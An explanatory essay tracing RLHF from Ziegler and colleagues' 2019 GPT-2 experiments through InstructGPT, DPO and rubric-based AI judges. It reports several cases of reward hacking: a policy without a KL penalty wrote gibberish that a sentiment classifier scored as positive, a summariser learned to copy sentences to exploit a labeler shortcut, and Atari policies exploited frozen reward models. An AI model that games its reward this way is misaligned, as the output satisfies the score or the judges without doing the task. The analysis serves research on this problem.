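In the code, the program applies the penalty token by token and adds the reward model's score at the last token. Hugging Face gives an example in which the prompt is "usually" and the response is ", he would". After one update, the log-ratios for the comma and the two words are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. If the text scores 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.15, the three rewards are about 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30. They add up to 0.36, the same as one deduction for the whole response. (Hugging Face's write-up also leaves out a minus sign here, and adds the penalty to the reward.)

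### What the KL penalty does

If PPO worked perfectly, the policy would end up as

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy reweights the pretrained model's probabilities by the score. Suppose $\rho$ is equally likely to write two texts, and one scores 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often, and with $\beta = 0.03$ about 790 times as often. A text that $\rho$ would practically never write stays rare unless its score is very high. At this optimum every text gets the same final reward $R$, because the deduction exactly offsets any advantage in score, so changing the policy further would not raise the average reward.

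Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's writing varied. It also keeps the writing close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where that model's scores are meaningful. For the style tasks, the penalty is also part of the task definition, because the labelers judged only how cheerful or descriptive a text was, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the writing coherent and on topic.

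Without the penalty, the policy learned to write gibberish that scored well. In this test, the score came from a program that rates how positive a text is. Given three quite different passages from novels, the policy continued each one with the same string, which included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The program rated such output as 99.97% likely to be positive. The team then added an entropy bonus, as in the 2017 method, but the policy still wrote gibberish.

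The right value of $\beta$ depends on the task. The team fixed it at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In other experiments, runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended up at quite different distances from $\rho$, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the team therefore chose the distance and let the program adjust $\beta$:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)$$

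The target divergence from GPT-2 was 6 for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing. If the target is 6 and the divergence reaches 9, it is 50% above the target. The formula caps this error at 20% and raises $\beta$ by a tenth of that, or 2%. $\beta$ keeps rising at each step until the divergence falls back to the target. Over 24 tokens, a divergence of 6 averages 0.25 per token, so the policy typically gives each token it writes about 1.3 times the probability that GPT-2 would.

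### Collecting labels while the policy changes

With online collection, the total number of labels required before the $n$-th text is

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

where $N_0$ is the number of labels collected at the start and $N$ is the final total. If $N_0$ were 10,000 and $N$ were 60,000, the requirement would be about 32,000 after a quarter of the run and 47,500 halfway through. The rate of labelling falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the end of the run. In 2017 it had also fallen, but along a curve that never reached zero.

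If the labels fall behind schedule, PPO pauses until they catch up, whereas the 2017 agents kept playing while labelers worked. The program keeps at least 1,000 questions waiting so that labelers don't run out of work. It trains the reward model once before PPO begins and 19 more times during the run. Each time, the reward model restarts from $\rho$ with a new random last layer and trains for one pass through all the labels so far. In the Atari experiments, the reward model was updated continuously and trained only on the latest 3,000 labels.

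To measure progress, some questions include two texts from the original model, $\rho$, and two from the current policy. The labelers' choices show how often the current policy beats the original. The program then adds these answers to the reward model's training data.

### Part by part against 2017

| Part | 2017: games and robots | 2019: text |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | better of two clips, with "tie" and "can't tell" | best of four texts, with no other answers |
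| Starting points | usually different for each clip | same prompt for all four |
| Reward model | small separate networks, trained from scratch | separate network, starting from GPT-2 |
| What the model scores | every time step, summed over a clip | the whole text, once |
| Starting policy | random | pretrained language model |
| Learning algorithm | A2C or TRPO | PPO |
| Discount factor | 0.99 or 0.995 | 1 |
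| Limit on the policy | entropy bonus | KL penalty |
| Timing of labels | throughout training | throughout training, or all at the start |
| Source of synthetic labels | the task's own reward | a program trained on product reviews |
| Ensemble | three networks | none described |
| Choice of questions | pairs on which the networks disagree | samples from the model, with no selection by disagreement |
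| Assumed random answers | 10% | none described |

The basic loop of judging, modelling and training is the same, and the policy still learns by a policy gradient method.

Ziegler and colleagues kept comparisons partly because they had run into problems with ratings from 1 to 10 in an earlier version. Ratings can carry more information than comparisons, but two good labelers would often use the scale differently, so the team had to convert their ratings before combining them. When most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless worker could escape notice with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing policy. Knox and Stone had suspected the same of their own trainers ten years earlier.

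The team also kept synthetic labels but needed a new source for them, because a passage from a novel has no built-in score that researchers can hide, as an Atari game does. They trained a small network to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, treated its output as the true reward, and had a simulated labeler always pick the text that the network rated highest. Like the game scores, this tested whether the procedure could recover a known goal, although the "true" reward now came from a trained network that made mistakes.

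The team kept the reward model and the policy as separate networks, despite several attempts to combine them. A shared network would have needed less computation, and policy training might have helped the reward model stay strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it. But the reward model had at most 60,000 labels to train on, while the policy trained on 2 million texts. To stay good at both tasks, a shared network would have had to go over the labels many times, and it would have memorised them. Ibarz and colleagues had also found shared weights unstable on Atari.

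### Why the changes suit text

Ziegler and colleagues explain that they moved from pairs to sets of four to reduce how much labelers had to read for each comparison. A labeler given a 500-token article and two 75-token summaries reads 650 tokens to judge one summary better than another. With four summaries, the labeler reads 800 tokens and judges one better than three others. Game clips have no long shared introduction, so adding more clips to each question would have saved less time.

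The shared prompt also removes a difficulty from 2017, when labelers had to ignore that one clip might start from a better position than the other. A language model can start from the same prompt any number of times. The formula for four options has a disadvantage that the team doesn't discuss. If two of the four summaries are almost identical, people who like them will split their choices between the two, and the formula will underestimate how popular each one is.

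The change from a reward at every step to one score for the whole text probably follows from what people judge. Atari play was presented to the agent as one endless episode, and labelers saw only short clips of it, so the reward model had to learn to give a reward at any step. A labeler reads a whole summary, and its quality isn't the sum of each word's contribution, since one "not" can make a correct sentence false. Discounting also makes little sense when the score comes at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first of 75 tokens would get less than half as much credit for the score as the last.

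When a whole passage gets a single score, PPO needs many examples to determine which tokens caused a low one. In the 2020 forum post *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks why people shouldn't just mark the bad tokens. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", the mistake is in one word, and a judgement on the entire passage doesn't show which one. The objection seems right for errors of this kind. It works less well for a summary that leaves out the main point, because there is no wrong word to mark.

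Starting from GPT-2 instead of a random policy affects almost everything else in the method. There are about $10^{113}$ possible sequences of 24 tokens, and a policy that chose tokens at random would almost never write a sentence, so labelers would have nothing to compare. A random starting policy worked on Atari, where there are at most eighteen joystick moves and random play sometimes scores a point. GPT-2's first samples are already readable, so labelers can judge style or accuracy from the start.

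A competent starting policy also makes the KL penalty useful. If $\rho$ chose evenly among $K$ actions, the divergence would be

$$\text{KL}(\pi, \text{uniform}) = \log K - H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. Since $\log K$ is a constant, penalising this divergence is the same as paying an entropy bonus. The 2017 bonus can therefore be seen as a KL penalty that pulls the policy towards random play. For text, random choice means nonsense, which would explain why the entropy bonus didn't prevent gibberish.

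A commenter on nostalgebraist's post suggested that the lack of a KL penalty is enough to explain why offline training failed in 2017. This is an informed guess that none of the experiments tested directly. It is plausible because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't move far into situations the labels never covered. But the Atari agents couldn't have used the same remedy, because they started with random play and had to move away from it to learn anything.

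### What was left out

Ziegler and colleagues don't describe using an ensemble or choosing questions by disagreement. They mention methods for picking informative questions only as an option for later work with batched data collection. They don't say why they dropped the 2017 approach, but Irving and Amodei had already dropped it in their Atari work with Ibarz and colleagues because it brought no benefit. Compute was probably another reason. A reward network for the robots had only thousands of weights, so training three took little compute, while three copies of GPT-2 would have tripled the compute needed for a reward model with 774 million weights.

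The 2019 method also drops the assumption that 10% of answers are random, again without explanation. The assumption would have changed little in the example with four scores, where it raises the predicted chance of the least likely option from about 10% to 12%. It matters most when the reward model is nearly certain, which should be rare because people often disagree about summaries. Training on each label only once also makes the network less likely to memorise a mistaken answer. Labelers no longer had "tie" and "can't tell" buttons, so someone who saw no difference between the best two texts had to pick one anyway, which adds some noise to the labels.

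The published description leaves out some details that mattered. Hugging Face's team matched OpenAI's learning curves on the style tasks almost exactly, but only after investigating the implementation of Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a network's weights. Adam adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and PyTorch adds it at a slightly different point in the calculation than the version OpenAI used. After two rounds of training, the policy had changed about six times as much with PyTorch's version. The team did not try to reproduce the summarisation results in full, because they found the training slow and brittle. One run took almost four days on a rented machine at about $31 an hour and cost close to $3,000, compared with about $25 for an Atari game in 2017.

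## What the 2019 experiments on GPT-2 found

Ziegler and colleagues described their results as mixed. About 5,000 labels were enough to teach GPT-2 to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style. For summaries, they used up to 60,000 labels per model, and GPT-2 learned mainly to copy whole sentences. The labelers, but not the researchers, preferred these copies to summaries written by people.

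### A simulated labeler

The team first tested the method with the simulated labeler, whose choices all came from the network trained on Amazon reviews. They used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and ran each setting five times. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the policy scored nearly as high as one trained with PPO directly on the network's output. Early in training, the runs with a reward model sometimes improved faster than the direct ones, much as in the 2017 experiments.

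Because the team knew the true score, they could estimate how well a perfect policy would do at a given KL divergence from GPT-2. They drew many continuations from the original model and reweighted them with the formula for the ideal policy. After 2 million texts, the length of all the main runs, PPO still fell well short of this optimum, though longer training largely closed the gap. Better labels alone would therefore not have been enough to reach the optimum. The estimate works only fairly close to the original model, because reweighting needs roughly $e^{\text{KL}}$ samples per prompt, which is about 3,000 at a divergence of 8 but about 500 million at 20.

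The simulated labeler's answers were always consistent and free of input errors, so it was useful for testing the training procedure but unreliable for estimating how many labels real people would need to provide.

### Cheerful and descriptive continuations

In the style tasks, labelers read a passage of 32 to 64 tokens from a novel and chose among four continuations. For the cheerful style, they picked the most "positive and happy" one, taking into account the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as the events. For the descriptive style, they considered only physical details, such as how a scene looks, sounds or smells. They also had about 50 examples labeled by the researchers.

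To compare two models, the team took 1,024 new passages and generated two continuations from each model. Three labelers each picked the best of the four, and the majority decided. The table gives the share of passages on which the model trained on 5,000 offline labels won.

| Opponent | Cheerful | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning on labels | 88% | 86% |
| model trained on the review network's score | 77% | no comparison |
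| model trained on 20,000 offline labels | 48% | 47% |
| model trained on 5,000 online labels | 50% | 48% |

With 1,024 passages, chance can move such a percentage by a point or two, so the last two rows are close to ties. Differences between training runs are probably larger, but Ziegler and colleagues had no estimate of them. When a model trained on 2,500 descriptiveness labels did badly, they attributed it to luck in the reinforcement learning. The same number of labels was enough for the cheerful style.

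People needed to give only 5,000 labels while the simulated labeler needed to give at least 20,000, but the tests had different standards. The simulated runs had to match a policy with direct access to the exact score, whereas labelers only had to prefer the human-trained models to the original GPT-2. The human-trained models were also six times as large. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier work in which a pretrained model learned to recognise positive reviews from very few labelled examples. GPT-2 had probably already learned most of what it needed to tell a cheerful passage from a gloomy one, which would also explain why offline labels did as well as online ones.

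The 77% result shows the advantage of human labels over a ready-made automatic score. In one scene, a character called Ailia stands up in front of a man, Gunnar. The model trained on the review network continued with "I love this. I love this whole room", which would suit a hotel review. The model trained on human labels had Gunnar smile at Ailia and wait for her to smile back.

Ziegler and colleagues print nine random samples from the model trained on human judgments to write cheerful continuations, three for each of three passages. Seven of them mention a smile, while none of the nine from the original GPT-2 does. In one passage, characters who want to help terrified villagers walk into a police station, and in all three of the trained model's continuations the officer smiles at them. Nine samples are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the model had learned an easy way to satisfy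 the labelers. Nobody minded, because a smile does make a scene happier and the task required nothing else.

Hugging Face's later reproduction gives some independent support for the style results, although the team had to substitute similar data for some original files that had been lost or corrupted. Its learning curves matched the original ones, which confirms that the training works as described but does not show that new readers would like the texts.

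### Why the team chose summaries

Irving told Filan in 2022 that the researchers chose summarisation because the task seemed "closed", meaning that a summary depends only on the article. A labeler could judge a summary by reading only the summary and the article, and the researchers could check the labeler's choice in the same way. This made summarisation a reasonable next step for a team that eventually wanted people to judge much harder answers.

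Irving no longer believed that an article contains all the information needed to summarise it. A good summary may explain jargon that the article leaves undefined, which requires outside knowledge. In one dataset he had worked with, many summaries converted sums of money into another currency, using exchange rates that didn't appear in the articles.

The 2019 instructions reflect the same assumption, telling labelers that a summary is bad if it "includes information that doesn't appear" in the source. This rule is sensible for a model that often makes things up, and a summary made only of copied sentences always satisfies it. But the rule also counts against a summary that correctly explains a technical term that the source doesn't define.

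### Summaries that beat the human ones

The team used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with the sites' highlights as reference summaries, and Reddit posts, with the posters' own "TL;DR" lines as references. Labelers had to choose the summary that was most useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. For news, they also had to penalize quotations that weren't word for word. The instructions didn't mention copying.

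The main model for each collection learned from 60,000 online labels and never saw the reference summaries. The team compared it with several alternatives. A supervised model learned only to imitate the reference summaries. A combined model started from the supervised one and then trained on 60,000 labels. The simplest alternative, lead-3, copied the first three sentences of the text. For each pair of systems, three labelers compared one summary from each on 1,024 texts. The table shows how often the main model won.

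| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| combined model | 80% | 74% |
| reference summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| main method with 60,000 offline labels | 64% | 65% |
| main method with 30,000 online labels | 40% | 62% |
| main method with 15,000 online labels | 79% | 47% |

Labelers preferred the main GPT-2 model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time, but this is weak evidence that it had learned to summarise better than people. The model lost to lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of a text and needs no training. Labelers preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. They evidently liked something about copied sentences that the human summaries lacked.

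The results for different numbers of labels are also erratic. On Reddit, the model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 15,000 but lost to the one with 30,000. On news, it beat the one with 30,000 and narrowly lost to the one with 15,000. More labels should not make a model worse, so variation between runs probably explains much of this.

The ranking by ROUGE, an automatic score, differed from the labelers' ranking. On news, the supervised model averaged 31.1 and the main model 28.7, though labelers preferred the main model four times out of five. The combined model had the highest average in both collections, with 31.6 on news, just ahead of lead-3. ROUGE measures how closely a summary resembles the reference summaries, which the supervised and combined models had learned to imitate, so these scores don't show that the labelers were wrong.

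The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, reported in 2019 that the summarisation model had needed 60,000 human judgements to do about as well as lead-3. Rohin Shah, one of its contributors, still approved of human evaluation, which he thought much more robust than any automatic measure. His view is reasonable in general, but here the same labelers supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, which Ziegler and colleagues themselves called "perilous". A policy that exploits a quirk in the labelers' choices will do well in both training and evaluation.

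### What the model copied

The main model copied 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts whole from the source, and 98% in its summaries of news articles, although it had no built-in copying mechanism. The next table compares copying with accuracy. The researchers judged accuracy themselves on 30 summaries per model from each collection, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.

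| Model | Sentences copied whole, Reddit | Sentences copied whole, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| supervised | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| combined | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| main model | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

In the text, Ziegler and colleagues give the main model's accuracy as 90% and 95%, but the counts work out to 87% and 97%. The counts are more reliable, because no whole number out of 30 gives 95%.

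Copying is an easy way to be accurate, since a sentence taken from an article usually stays true in a summary. The models that paraphrased more did it badly, swapping people's names or joining parts of different sentences into a false one. OpenAI's post describes these models' summaries as plausible-looking but often untrue. A labeler who carefully checked every statement would therefore also have preferred the main model to the other three.

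The original GPT-2 copied only now and then, but training can turn a small preference into a strong habit. The formula for the ideal policy gives a rough idea of how small. Suppose that copying adds the same amount $\Delta r$ to any summary's score, and treat the share of copied sentences as the probability of copying. To raise it from 4% to 71% on Reddit, where $\beta$ was 0.03, the formula requires

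$$\Delta r = \beta \ln\frac{0.71/0.29}{0.04/0.96} \approx 0.03 \times 4.1 \approx 0.12$$

The reward model's scores for the original GPT-2 have a standard deviation of 1, so an advantage of about an eighth of a standard deviation would be enough. PPO doesn't reach the ideal policy, so the real advantage was probably larger. Still, a bias too weak to notice in individual labels could have had a large effect on the final model.

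The models were somewhat selective about what they copied. On news, 78% of the main model's summaries began with the same three words as the article, but this fell to 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:" or "Fully charged:". On Reddit, the share fell from 28% to 0.2% when the post opened with a word such as "hi", "okay" or "so". Ziegler and colleagues therefore called their models "smart copiers". They said they couldn't attribute this skill to the reward model, because the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

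### Were the labelers taking a shortcut?

The labelers also preferred copied sentences to the reference summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message, so accuracy can't fully explain the labelers' choices. The researchers concluded that labelers wanted to work quickly and followed a rule that OpenAI put as "if the summary copies, then select it". It takes seconds to see that a sentence comes from the article, but much longer to check a paraphrase. Ziegler and colleagues state as fact that some labelers did this, but don't say how they found out.

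The reference summaries are weaker evidence for a shortcut than this suggests, because some of the Reddit ones are jokes. One of the paper's random samples is a long post about a musician called Emma Blackery, which the poster summarized as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The main model copied four sentences from near the beginning of the post almost word for word, and these are more informative than the poster's summary.

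The news references have problems too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their labelers much more closely, but the labelers still rated lead-3 above the news references. The team checked the cases with the largest gaps and found the ratings reasonable, because many of the references in those cases left out a key point or contained facts that weren't in the article. On Reddit posts, however, the labelers rated simple copying poorly, though the team had also filtered those posts for quality.

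So the labelers' preference for copying on news was at least partly justified, and Reddit provides stronger evidence that they took a shortcut. A news article usually opens with its main point, but a Reddit post often opens with background, so its first three sentences should rarely make the best summary. Careful readers seem unlikely to prefer those sentences to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, even allowing for the summaries that are jokes.

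### How often people agreed

The team also measured agreement directly. During data collection, 5% of the questions each went to five different labelers. The researchers later took 100 of these questions for each of two tasks, all with texts from the original GPT-2, and two researchers answered each question. The table gives the probability that two people picked the same text out of four.

| | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
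|---|---|---|
| random choice | 25% | 25% |
| two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| a researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The margin of error is about two percentage points for pairs of labelers and five for the other pairs. In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues give 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but their table lists those figures as the agreement between two labelers. The table is more likely to be right, because it comes with the margins of error and a description of the method.

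Even two researchers who understood the task in the same way and tried to be consistent disagreed about two times in five. Some disagreement is unavoidable because four samples from a single model can be about equally good. The labelers did considerably worse on Reddit, where their agreement with the researchers covered only about 17% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, while the researchers' agreement with each other covered 48%. Stiennon and colleagues later reported 77% agreement between labelers and researchers on choices between two summaries, which covers 54% of the distance because chance is 50%.

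The agreement rates on Reddit also fit the idea of a shortcut. Labelers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, as they would if many of them used a rule that the researchers didn't. For cheerful continuations, labelers agreed with the researchers more often than with one another. The gap on Reddit is only eight percentage points and the margins of error are wide, so this is weak evidence.

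Scale AI, the company that supplied the labelers, screened for careless work. A few trusted labelers first learned the task and answered many questions. Scale used the questions on which several of them agreed as benchmarks, mixed these into its freelancers' work, and removed people who did badly on them. This catches someone who clicks at random but may miss a shortcut that the trusted labelers also use, since the benchmark answers would reflect it too. The benchmarks also used only texts from the original GPT-2, so as training changed the model, a freelancer could in principle tell the benchmark questions from the real ones.

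### The case for collecting labels in batches

Ziegler and colleagues believed that label quality was the main limit on their results, and that online collection had made it worse. Scale typically had to return each label within about half an hour of the policy writing the text. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The team often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. They had expected online collection to be crucial, so they used the same fast system even for the offline experiments, which didn't need it.

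Online data collection also made the software harder to build and repair. Labeling, reward model training and policy training all ran together, so a fault in one could ruin the whole run. The researchers often had to switch to offline training to find and fix a fault, then switch back. In one overnight run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which labelers had been told never to choose.

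The benefit of online collection is less certain than these costs. It gave no benefit on the style tasks. For summaries, labelers preferred the online model to the offline one 65% of the time on news. On Reddit, Ziegler and colleagues report 71% in their introduction and 64% in their table of results. The 64% is safer because the table comes with an account of how they made the comparison. They also found that the offline model's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate. On the ROUGE average, online collection was ahead by three points on news and only about 0.1 on Reddit, and the team conceded that the news gap could be largely noise. Each figure compares single training runs, and changing the number of labels produced swings just as large in both directions. But labelers preferred the online model on both news and Reddit, and this fits the earlier failures in Atari, where policies exploited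 reward models that were no longer being trained.

The team proposed batched collection as a compromise:

1. Labelers judge a large batch of texts from the original model.
2. The reward model trains on that batch, and the team then freezes it.
3. The policy trains against the frozen reward model.
4. Labelers judge a new batch, written by the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

Labeling a batch can take days, which leaves time to check the labels before training on them. The researchers can also rerun one step on its own. Human labels are expensive, so there will never be very many, and the researchers can retrain the reward model from GPT-2 on all of them each time. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Jiwei Li and colleagues that reached similar conclusions for a simple dialogue task, after simulations showed batched and online training working about equally well.

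Collecting labels in batches doesn't remove the danger of a frozen reward model. The policy can still find loopholes during step 3, and labelers won't see the results until the next batch. The KL penalty is meant to limit the damage until then, and the labelers are meant to recognise the loopholes when they see them. More batches from the same labelers would not have helped with the policy's copying, which those labelers liked.

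### Sharing a network

The team failed to combine the reward model and the policy in one network, though they hoped later work would succeed. The policy's network did, however, also produce the value function, the estimate of expected reward that PPO needs. Stiennon and colleagues later got clearly higher rewards by giving the value function a separate network, which kept its early updates from damaging the pretrained policy.

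### Tasks with less room for disagreement

Batched collection would give the team time to find careless labelers, but it wouldn't make the labelers' task any easier. Someone may be able to say quite reliably whether a summary is accurate, grammatical, free of repetition and covers the main points. Choosing the best of four is harder when one has a small error, another misses something important and a third is clumsy, because honest people can weigh these faults differently. This makes it difficult to tell an honest labeler with unusual priorities from a careless one.

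The problem also affected the research. During the project, the researchers regularly judged their models' output themselves because they knew they would do it honestly. But they were uneasy about publishing judgements of their own work, and included only the accuracy counts.

Averaging more labels would reduce random disagreement, but Ziegler and colleagues thought it wouldn't solve all the practical difficulties. It also wouldn't remove a shortcut that most labelers share. The researchers suggested instead asking labelers what is wrong with a summary or how they would correct it. Two people may disagree about which fault is worst, yet each can accept that the other has found a real one. A labeler who has to name a fault also can't pick a summary just because it copies. The proposal resembles the single-objection debates that Irving had suggested earlier that year, except that a person would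 make the objection.

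## Which parts of the method lasted, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI returned to summarising Reddit posts and tried to fix the previous year's problems. They switched to the batched data collection proposed in 2019, worked much more closely with labelers, started from a policy already trained to imitate human summaries, and used larger models.

### From better summaries to general instructions

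The researchers paid labelers by the hour and first trained them on shared examples, sometimes immediately explaining which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room. Before reading the post, they wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post would miss. This probably also made labelers less likely to pick a summary just because it copied from the post, since they had to interpret it first.

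Researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and labelers agreed with researchers at least that often on the same kind of comparison. When the researchers discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95% of the time, so much of their disagreement may have come from oversights rather than differences in taste.

The new models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, up from 774 million in 2019. Labelers preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for their greater length. These figures are lower than the 96% from 2019 but more convincing, because the 2019 model got its result mainly by copying.

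Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by calculating the share of neighbouring word pairs in a summary that also occur in the same order in the source.

| Model | Reddit, 1.3B | Reddit, 6.7B | News, 1.3B | News, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretrained only | 66.7% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| supervised on Reddit summaries | 49.0% | 48.9% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| then trained on human feedback | 53.3% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 51.2% |

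The 2019 figures counted whole sentences, so these percentages can't be compared with them, but the direction of change can. In 2019, training on feedback raised whole-sentence copying on Reddit from 4% to 71%. In 2020, it increased copying by about five percentage points in the smaller model and reduced it by three to six points in the larger one.

The supervised start probably explains a good part of this. The combined model of 2019 had one too and copied little, but it often got facts wrong and lost to the copying model. By 2020 a model that paraphrased could also satisfy careful readers, probably more because of larger models and better labels than because of the supervised start. The team changed everything at once, so nobody can tell exactly how much each change contributed. Labelers and researchers still mildly preferred copying. Given two summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised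 model, labelers chose the one that copied more 58% of the time, and researchers 62%.

The project took labelers thousands of hours, and training the larger policy by reinforcement learning took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. The team couldn't afford to have labelers spend as many hours writing good summaries for a supervised model to imitate. The results therefore don't show that an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them.

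Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same loop to whatever OpenAI's customers asked its models to do. Summaries made up only about 4% of these requests. About 40 contract labelers wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The team trained GPT-3 on the examples, then with PPO against a reward model fitted to the rankings, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, which partly addresses the concern from 2019 about using the same people for training and evaluation.

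### Who makes the comparisons

In his lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) says that InstructGPT's three steps (imitation, a reward model, then reinforcement learning) became the standard recipe for a few years. He also notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI. *PrefPO* (2026), a paper on improving prompts, credits Constitutional AI (2022) with showing that a language model can choose between two answers using a set of written principles.

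Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In the later stages of training, the company tries to align the model with the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that the company uses this document to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. In this arrangement people still supply the standard, but much of it now takes the form of written principles instead of thousands of separate choices.

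Many recent systems use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes agents that research a question and write a report. An AI judge checks the report against each criterion, and the main part of the reward is the weighted average:

$$R_{\text{rubric}}(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_i(y)$ is the judge's score for it. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a report meets only the first and third, it gets $4/6$, or about 0.67. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a similar approach for human labelers in 2019, using narrower questions that leave less room for disagreement.

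Human comparisons can also train a model to write the rubrics used to judge answers. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for models that offer emotional support. The language model that writes the rubrics earns more reward when its rubric favours the answer that people preferred. The rubrics then apply to answers nobody has compared.

Replacing human judges with AI is cheaper and faster, but it doesn't remove the problem of using one judge for both training and evaluation. In *MatrixReward* (2026), one model writes three to five rubrics for each request, and a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, applies them during training. The same Qwen model then judges the trained policy on all four benchmarks. Any bias in its judgments would raise both the reward and the final scores, as the labelers' preference for copying did in 2019.

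*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses several frontier models to produce the training labels for its judge. Each model scores an answer on every criterion, and the researchers keep the median score. This reduces the effect of one model's mistakes but can't correct a bias they all share.

### Doing without a separate reward model

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tried to combine the policy and the reward model in one network, but failed. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a different way to do it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

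The derivation starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. That formula gives the best policy for any reward, so it can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

As before, $\rho$ is the model that training starts from, though this is now usually a supervised model. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the ideal policy's probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible text, which is hopeless. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

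$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the usual reward model loss, except that an answer's score is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has become to write it.

At the start $\pi$ equals $\rho$, so both scores are zero and the predicted chance that people prefer $y_w$ is 50%. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the scores become about 0.07 and −0.07, and the prediction rises only to 53%. To reach 73%, training has to make the preferred answer about 150 times as likely as it was at the start and the other about 1/150 as likely. Changes this large are normal for whole passages, because a passage's probability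 is a product over many tokens.

In DPO, each comparison changes the policy in proportion to the error in the policy's prediction, as in training a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, and it matched or improved on existing methods for summaries and single dialogue replies.

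DPO became popular mostly because it was simple. Lambert says it dominated openly released models in 2024 and delivered roughly 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost. He used it on several generations of models, including Olmo 3.

Separate reward models remained in use, though many changed form. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* is a language model that writes out its reasoning before its scores, whereas the 2019 network produced a single number. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, the policy also acts as the critic on tasks such as creative writing. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), it makes pairwise comparisons based on internal rubrics. The use of comparisons has therefore lasted longer than the particular network that the 2017 team built to learn from them.

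### When the judgements arrive

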